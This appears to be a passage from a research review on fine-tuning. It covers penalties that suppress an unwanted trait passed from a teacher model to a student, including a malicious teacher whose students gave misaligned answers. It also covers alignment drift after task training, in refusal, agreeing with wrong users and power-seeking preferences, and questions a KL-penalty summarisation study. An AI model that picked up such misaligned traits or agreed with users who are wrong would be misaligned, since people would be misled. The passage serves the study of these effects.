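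The corridor penalty targets only the trait. Liu and colleagues prepared a fixed set of questions with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. From the probabilities the student gives these answers, they calculate a single number, c, which measures how far the student has moved towards the trait since the start of training. The penalty is

λ · [max(0, c − τ)² + max(0, −c − τ)²].

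The penalty is zero while c is between −τ and τ. Without a penalty, c ended at 1.60 on average. If τ were 0.1, the study's λ of 0.05 would give a penalty of 0.05 × 1.5², or about 0.11, at c = 1.60.

With the corridor penalty, c ended at 0.00 on average, but 6.5% of the answers were still misaligned, so c evidently doesn't capture the whole trait. The results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, so it is unclear whether the corridor or the strongest KL penalty suppressed the trait more. The corridor penalty did have a clear advantage in accuracy.

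That advantage did not hold for every model. In a second experiment, the teacher had a favourite animal instead of a malicious character. The corridor penalty reduced a Llama student's preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but training accuracy fell by about four points. Like bias-adjusted DPO, the method requires the developer to name the unwanted trait in advance. Training the students with rank-8 LoRA did not prevent the transfer.

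### Drift from ordinary task training

Training on harmless tasks can also change a model's tendencies. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, agreeing with users who are wrong, and preferring outcomes that increase the model's own power. The average change in score, up or down, was 5.0 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5 points after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

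They then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models, each with 3 billion parameters. The table covers 112 comparisons with the starting models, and they used a margin of five points to decide whether a score had changed.

| β | Average change | Scores that changed | Scores that stayed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
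| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The remaining comparisons were inconclusive. The strongest penalty roughly halved the average measured change. The true reduction may be larger, because measurement error alone would make even an unchanged model appear to change somewhat.

In the experiments with all four models, plain fine-tuning improved about as many scores as it worsened. Elcock and colleagues found that the penalty also reduced beneficial changes, so less drift is not always better.

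The changes also appeared in the models' internal states. For refusal, Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations on prompts it should refuse and those on prompts it should answer. In one of the 3-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics, this distance shrank to 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and to 92% at higher values of β.

Stopping early would not have prevented much of the drift. In the same model, plain fine-tuning lowered the score for following instructions by 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 points by the end. Some other scores fell early and then partly recovered.

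### Why the summaries turned neutral

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that a KL penalty itself changes the character of a model's answers. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then calculated the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, which is lower when more summaries are neutral. ROUGE-L, in the last column below, measures overlap with a reference summary.

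| Training | β | Sentiment variance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (reference model) | – | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | 37.1 |

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose sentiment variance is 0.210, so increasing β should bring the policy's variance closer to that value. Instead, both the variance and the ROUGE-L score move further from the reference model's as β rises. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes summaries neutral, but the penalty as they define it can't easily explain these results. An implementation error or an uncontrolled difference between the runs is a more likely explanation.

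They also report that the penalty accounts for 82% of the suppression of emotional words. However, that figure is the share of the penalty's own effect on these words that was negative. The equivalent share was 75% for PPO's clipping and 58% for the reward. These shares don't measure how large each effect was, so they can't establish which part of the training objective was mainly responsible for the suppression.

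The summaries probably did become more neutral, since human judges noticed it too. A simpler explanation would be that the reward model favours neutral wording, in which case a correctly applied KL penalty would slow the change. DPO summaries also became more neutral as β rose, with variance falling from 0.168 at β = 0.1 to 0.141 at β = 0.5. This result is less puzzling for DPO, because Bhatia and colleagues also saw DPO policies move further with a larger β.
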